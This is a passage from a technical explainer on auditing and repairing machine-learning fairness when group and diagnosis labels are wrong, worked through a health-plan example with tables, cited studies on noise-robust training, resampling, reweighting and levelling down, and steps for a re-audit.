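| Item | Health plan |
|---|---|
| Counts in recorded group A (TP, FN, FP, TN) | 121, 99, 359, 6,821 |
| Counts in recorded group B (TP, FN, FP, TN) | 36, 42, 126, 2,396 |
| Group labels | From registration records; none missing; 10% of each group wrong |
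| Outcome labels | From doctors' diagnoses; 1% of well members recorded as ill; no ill members omitted |
| Assumptions | The two errors are unrelated to each other and to the model's decisions |
| Recorded TPR gap | 8.9 points (95% interval −4.0 to 21.8) |
| Corrected TPR gap | 20 points (−10.6 to 50.6, treating the error rates as exact) |
| Conclusion at a tolerance of 5 points | Unresolved |
| Error that would overturn the corrected gap | 11 more false diagnoses in group B would reduce it to zero |

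The auditor should also give the evidence for each error rate and say how many people the audit left out. Tomar proposes further disclosures when group labels are incomplete, including a comparison with ordinary reruns of the same audit.

In this case, the auditor could resolve the finding by checking both labels for the 298 people recorded as ill. This would remove the false diagnoses and put the 200 real cases in the right groups, even if the errors were linked. The gap would again be 20 points, and its one-sided lower bound would again be above the tolerance.

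## Testing a repaired model with the same imperfect data

If the health plan decides to reduce its 20-point TPR gap, it can retrain the model or adjust its decisions, then audit it again. Wrong group labels can undermine both the repair and the new audit, because the developer and the auditor both rely on them.

### Fair on recorded groups, unfair on true ones

Suppose the plan's records put 4 of group B's 40 ill members in A and 4 of A's 160 in B, so each recorded group still has the right number of ill members. A repaired model flags 30 of the 40 ill members recorded in B and 120 of the 160 recorded in A, a TPR of 75% in both. But if it flags all four misplaced members of A and none of the four misplaced members of B, the true TPRs are 77.5% for A and 65% for B, so a gap of 12.5 points remains.

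Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) proved a limit on this damage in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*. A model that satisfies a fairness constraint on the recorded groups can violate it on a true group by at most the *total variation distance* between the true and recorded groups, which is the largest difference between them in the share of people of any type. When a recorded group is the same size as the true one, this distance is at most the share of true members whom the records misplace. That share is 10% for B and 2.5% for A. The example reaches both limits, since B's TPR is 10 points below the overall 75% and A's is 2.5 points above it.

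The limit is much looser when the recorded sizes are wrong. In the earlier records, 10% of each group was recorded in the other group. As a result, 16 of the 52 ill members recorded in B belong to A, so the limit for B is about 31 points.

A repair can also change how label errors relate to decisions. A model trained to favour people whom a proxy places in group B will also favour members of A whom the proxy misplaces in B. An auditor who corrected the first audit by assuming that label errors were unrelated to decisions can't assume the same of the repaired model.

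### Repairs that allow for wrong group labels

If label errors are random within each group, the developer can aim for a smaller measured gap. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* multiplies the tolerance by 1 − α − β, the factor by which the errors shrink the gap. With 10% random errors, the health plan would have to keep the measured TPR gap within 3.3 points to keep the true gap within 5. In a test on COMPAS data with 15% of race labels flipped, this method kept the true gap in selection rates close to the intended limit, with a small loss of accuracy. Training on the flipped labels without the adjustment produced a gap clearly above the limit.

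Wang and colleagues propose two methods that do not assume errors are random. *Distributionally robust optimization* needs only an upper limit on how much each recorded group differs from the true one. It trains a model to satisfy the constraint for every possible group within that limit. *Soft group assignments* need the probability of each true group given each recorded group, which the developer can estimate from a separate data set containing both labels. The model must then satisfy the constraint under every assignment of people to groups that fits those probabilities.

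They tested both methods on income and credit data with 10% to 50% of group labels changed at random. On average, both methods satisfied the constraints on the true groups at every noise level, while ordinary constrained training violated them more as noise increased. The robust methods made more prediction errors, especially the first. A model that flagged nobody would also satisfy the constraints, so a developer working with rare outcomes should check that a robust method has not ended up flagging almost nobody.

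Developers can also train against the covariance-based bounds. Elzayn and colleagues limit the regression slope during training and use a small set of true labels to force the two covariances to have the same sign. They tested this on the Florida part of their voter data, again with only 1,500 true labels. They set four limits, from 4 to 10 points, on each of three gaps and averaged the results over ten trials. Their method met all 12 targets. Training on the 1,500 labelled voters alone met none, as did a method that applies the constraint only to people with known labels. Soft group assignments met one of eight targets; the available version did not cover selection rates, so it could not be tested on the other four. The new method was sometimes less accurate, particularly when it limited the FPR gap.

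In *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023) enforce fairness only for people whose group a classifier can infer with confidence. They argue that a model is less able to discriminate against people whose group is hard to infer. On five data sets, their method balanced fairness and accuracy better than using every inferred label, and in most cases better than using true labels. But the argument does not cover every cause of unfairness. If members of group B in mixed neighbourhoods had poorer medical records, the model could miss their illnesses whether or not anyone could infer their group.

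Some methods use no group labels and instead give more weight to cases that the model predicts badly, in the hope that these include the disadvantaged group. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) lists improving results for the worst-off as one of six approaches to missing group data. Kenfack and colleagues warn that such methods often fail to help the specific group that is disadvantaged. Wrong outcome labels add another risk, because a healthy member with a false diagnosis looks like a patient the model missed and can receive extra weight.

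| Repair | What the developer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller tolerance | The share of each recorded group that belongs to the other | Assumes random errors within each group |
| Distributionally robust optimization | A limit on how far recorded groups differ from true ones | Can lose much accuracy |
| Soft group assignments | Data containing both true and recorded groups | Hard to optimize |
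| Covariance-based bounds | Calibrated group probabilities and some true labels | Needs enough labelled positives |
| Constraint on confidently inferred groups only | Data from which to infer groups, and a measure of uncertainty | Leaves out people who are hard to classify |
| No group labels | Nothing extra for training | May help the wrong people |

### Rebalancing the training data

When an outcome is rare, developers often train on equal numbers of positives and negatives. They discard negatives (*undersampling*), duplicate positives (*oversampling*) or create artificial positives by blending real ones (SMOTE).

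This inflates predicted risks. At a base rate of 2%, equalising the classes multiplies the odds of illness by 49, so a true risk of 10% becomes a predicted risk of about 84%. If the developer balances each group separately and the base rates differ, the inflation also differs. In a group with a base rate of 1%, the same 10% risk would become about 92%, so the same score would correspond to different true risks in the two groups.

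In return, the model usually ranks people no better. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained clinical models on ten data sets covering 605,842 patients. The three methods lowered AUROC by 0.002 to 0.01, and all made the predicted risks less accurate. A developer who wants to find more positives can instead lower the threshold of a calibrated model.

Recalibration can repair some of the damage that resampling does to calibration, but studies disagree on how much. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) found that undersampling raised expected calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395 on data with 70 negatives per positive, largely because so few cases remained. Recalibrating models after resampling cut the error by up to 66%. However, Andersen and colleagues cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibration did not fully correct the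 predicted risks. Calibration problems may also go unnoticed, since none of the 71 empirical studies reviewed in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reported a measure of calibration.

A common fairness repair, *reweighting*, gives each person a training weight of

share of people in the group × share of people with the outcome / share of people with both.

In the health plan, the base rates are equal, so every member gets a weight of 1. For ill members of B, for example, the weight is 0.2 × 0.02 / 0.004 = 1. Reweighting would therefore leave the 20-point TPR gap unchanged.

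When base rates differ, reweighting can harm the group with more illness. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated 3,000 data sets in which outcomes affected 7% to 14% of each group. In one setting, the minority made up 20% of the population and had a base rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for the majority. Reweighting gave positives in the minority a weight of about 0.79. The gap in missed cases shrank, but about three-quarters of the reduction came from the model missing more of the minority's cases. The minority's miss rate rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 extra missed cases per 10,000 members, while overall accuracy barely changed.

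These simulations used correct outcome labels. If the records omit many of a minority group's cases, the group's base rate looks too low, and reweighting can partly correct the problem.

### Comparisons of repairs

*When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson, 2023) is an early head-to-head comparison of 14 classifiers. Two had no fairness constraint, seven assumed that group labels were correct, three allowed for wrong labels, and two used no group labels. The researchers used four data sets, flipped each person's recorded sex with a probability of 10% to 90%, and measured gaps between groups using the true labels. They repeated each test ten times.

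Four fair classifiers did consistently well: reweighting, another method designed for correct labels, one noise-tolerant method and one that used no group labels. The two methods of Wang and colleagues had poor accuracy in these tests, although they had done well in their developers' experiments. No method was best on every data set, and complicated methods did not always beat simple ones.

However, the fairness measure was lenient because it averaged the signed TPR and FPR gaps. A TPR 10 points lower for women and an FPR 10 points higher would cancel out. The label errors were also random, which makes them easier to handle than the errors of most proxies. Ghosh and colleagues add that even a method trained without group labels needs them for testing, and for retesting later in case its performance changes.

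Wang and Singh (2025), in *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty*, varied the accuracy of the inferred group labels from 0% to 100% on COMPAS and credit-card data. They also tested models that predicted the party of 736 politicians, whose gender they inferred from social media. Of the six repairs, resampling and setting a separate threshold for each group were the most sensitive to wrong labels, while a method that makes the groups' input data more alike was the least sensitive.

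For the politicians, the ratio of the two genders' selection rates was 0.52 before any repair. The best repair using inferred gender raised it to 0.73, and the best using true gender raised it to 0.94. Wang and Singh recommend using inferred labels only if they are at least 75% accurate, and say that any of the six repairs is suitable if accuracy is above 90%.

The 75% rule is risky for a small group. If the health plan mislabelled 25% of each group, the group recorded as B would contain 30 ill members who belong to B and 40 who belong to A. A recorded TPR gap of 5 points would then mean a true gap of about 14 points. Wang and Singh measured fairness only by selection rates, so their results do not show whether repairs reduce gaps in missed cases.

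### Smaller gaps and worse results

A repair can close a gap without helping the group that was worse off. The table shows three ways to bring the health plan's TPR gap to zero.

| Model | TPR in A | TPR in B | Ill members missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 60% | 48 |
| B improves | 80% | 80% | 40 |
| B improves and A gets worse | 75% | 75% | 50 |
| Only A changes | 60% | 60% | 80 |

The last row is an example of *levelling down*. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports a similar effect in research on chest X-rays, where gaps sometimes shrank, even to zero, because diagnosis became less accurate. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found a pattern closer to the third row in tests on tabular data, where repairs tended to lower the selection rate, TPR and FPR of the most privileged group and raise those of the least privileged groups.

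### Missing labels and the choice of repair

Tomar tested whether missing group labels change which repair an audit recommends. The test used four census-based tasks, such as predicting income or employment. Each task's data was split into training and test sets in 28 ways, with five random seeds. The options were ordinary training, reweighting, two methods that blend training records, and separate thresholds for each group. Four selection rules prioritized different fairness or accuracy measures.

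Hiding some or all group labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of 22,400 comparisons. But when Tomar kept every label and reran the audit with another seed, the recommendation changed in 53.8% of comparisons. When all labels were hidden, it changed in 60.2%, but two of the repairs then produced the same model as ordinary training, and the audit broke ties alphabetically. Counting identical models once lowered this last rate to 43.7%.

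These figures do not prove that missing labels are harmless, because the reruns also drew different rows of data, while the comparisons with hidden labels kept the same rows. Tomar acknowledges that a rerun on fixed rows would probably change fewer recommendations, so some effects of missing labels might then stand out.

Tomar also checked whether repairs harmed combined groups, such as Black women. Among cases in which a repair reduced a race or sex gap by at least 1 point, Tomar looked for those in which the corresponding gap among race-by-sex groups grew by at least 1 point or the lowest accuracy of any such group fell by at least half a point. Either harm occurred in 94.2% of the apparent successes of separate thresholds, compared with a baseline of 55.0% for two runs of ordinary training that differed only in their random seed.

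Most of those apparent successes would never have led to a recommendation, because Tomar's main selection rule required overall accuracy within 1 point of ordinary training, and only 1.7% met it. Among the 256 cases that met it, the rate of harm was 61.7%, with a 95% interval of 53.5% to 70.1%, which includes the baseline.

On average, separate thresholds reduced accuracy by 13.3 points both overall and for the worst-off combined group. Part of this drop arose because the method was designed to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and the share of negatives left unflagged. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points for the worst-off group. Tomar concludes that the method mainly levels down, because equalising both error rates requires bringing other groups towards the group for which the model works worst. Which group was worst off also changed in 73.4% of the cases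 in which the worst-off group's accuracy fell, compared with a rerun baseline of 58.4%.

### What the audit should disclose

Tomar proposes nine disclosures to help readers interpret such results.

| Disclosure | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|
| Every repair considered, including close variants | Mistaking a change in the list for a real effect |
| The selection rule, accuracy tolerance and tie-breaker | Reading a recommendation without its conditions |
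| Repairs that give identical predictions | Counting a new name as a new model |
| How often results change on a rerun with all labels | Blaming missing labels for ordinary variation |
| The share of labels available and the number unknown | Taking claims about coverage on trust |
| Whether labels are missing at random, and for whom | Assuming that every group loses labels equally |
| Gaps for combined groups | Overlooking harm behind an improvement by race or sex |
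| The lowest group accuracy beside overall accuracy | Mistaking a loss for everyone for harm to one group |
| Which group is worst off, and how often that changes | Treating an unstable result as settled |

New York City already requires some of this for automated hiring tools, including the number of people whose group is unknown and results for combinations of sex and race. Tomar knows of no standard that requires the rerun baseline, the check for identical models or a report on the stability of the worst-off group.

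For rare outcomes, an auditor should add each group's TPR and counts of missed positives to the list, because accuracy barely reflects them.

Tomar hid labels only in the data used for the repairs, and kept complete labels for measuring the gaps and choosing among repairs. The results therefore do not show that an audit can measure a gap correctly when its own labels are missing.

### How to re-audit

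Before looking at the results, the auditor should choose the metric, the tolerance and the main groups to compare. The health plan could then take these steps.

1. **Use fresh data.** If the developer tries ten models and keeps the one with the smallest gap, chance helps select the winner. If all ten had a true gap of 20 points and their sampling errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would average about 7. Errors on the same patients are partly shared, so the effect would usually be smaller, but new patients remove it. The auditor should run the old and new models on the same new patients.

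2. **Obtain true labels for a sample.** The auditor could check both labels for everyone newly recorded as ill, and for a separate sample of people with no diagnosis. Error rates from the first audit are not enough, because the repair may have changed how errors relate to decisions.

3. **Measure a rerun baseline.** The developer should retrain both models several times, first changing only the random seed and then redrawing the training data. If the original model's gap ranged from 14 to 25 points across reruns, a gap of 15 from one repaired model would be weak evidence of improvement.

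4. **Report results for each subgroup.** The auditor should give the old and new counts of hits, misses and false alarms for each group and combination of groups, even when they are too small for a firm conclusion.

Suppose group B has 40 ill members in the new data, 20 women and 20 men. The old model flags 24 of them, 12 women and 12 men, and the new one flags 30. The new model flags eight patients that the old one missed and misses two that the old one flagged. If the models were equally good at finding group B's ill patients, a split at least this uneven among those ten patients would occur about 11% of the time, so the improvement is still uncertain. If the eight were all women and the two were both men, the new model would find all 20 women but only 10 of the men.
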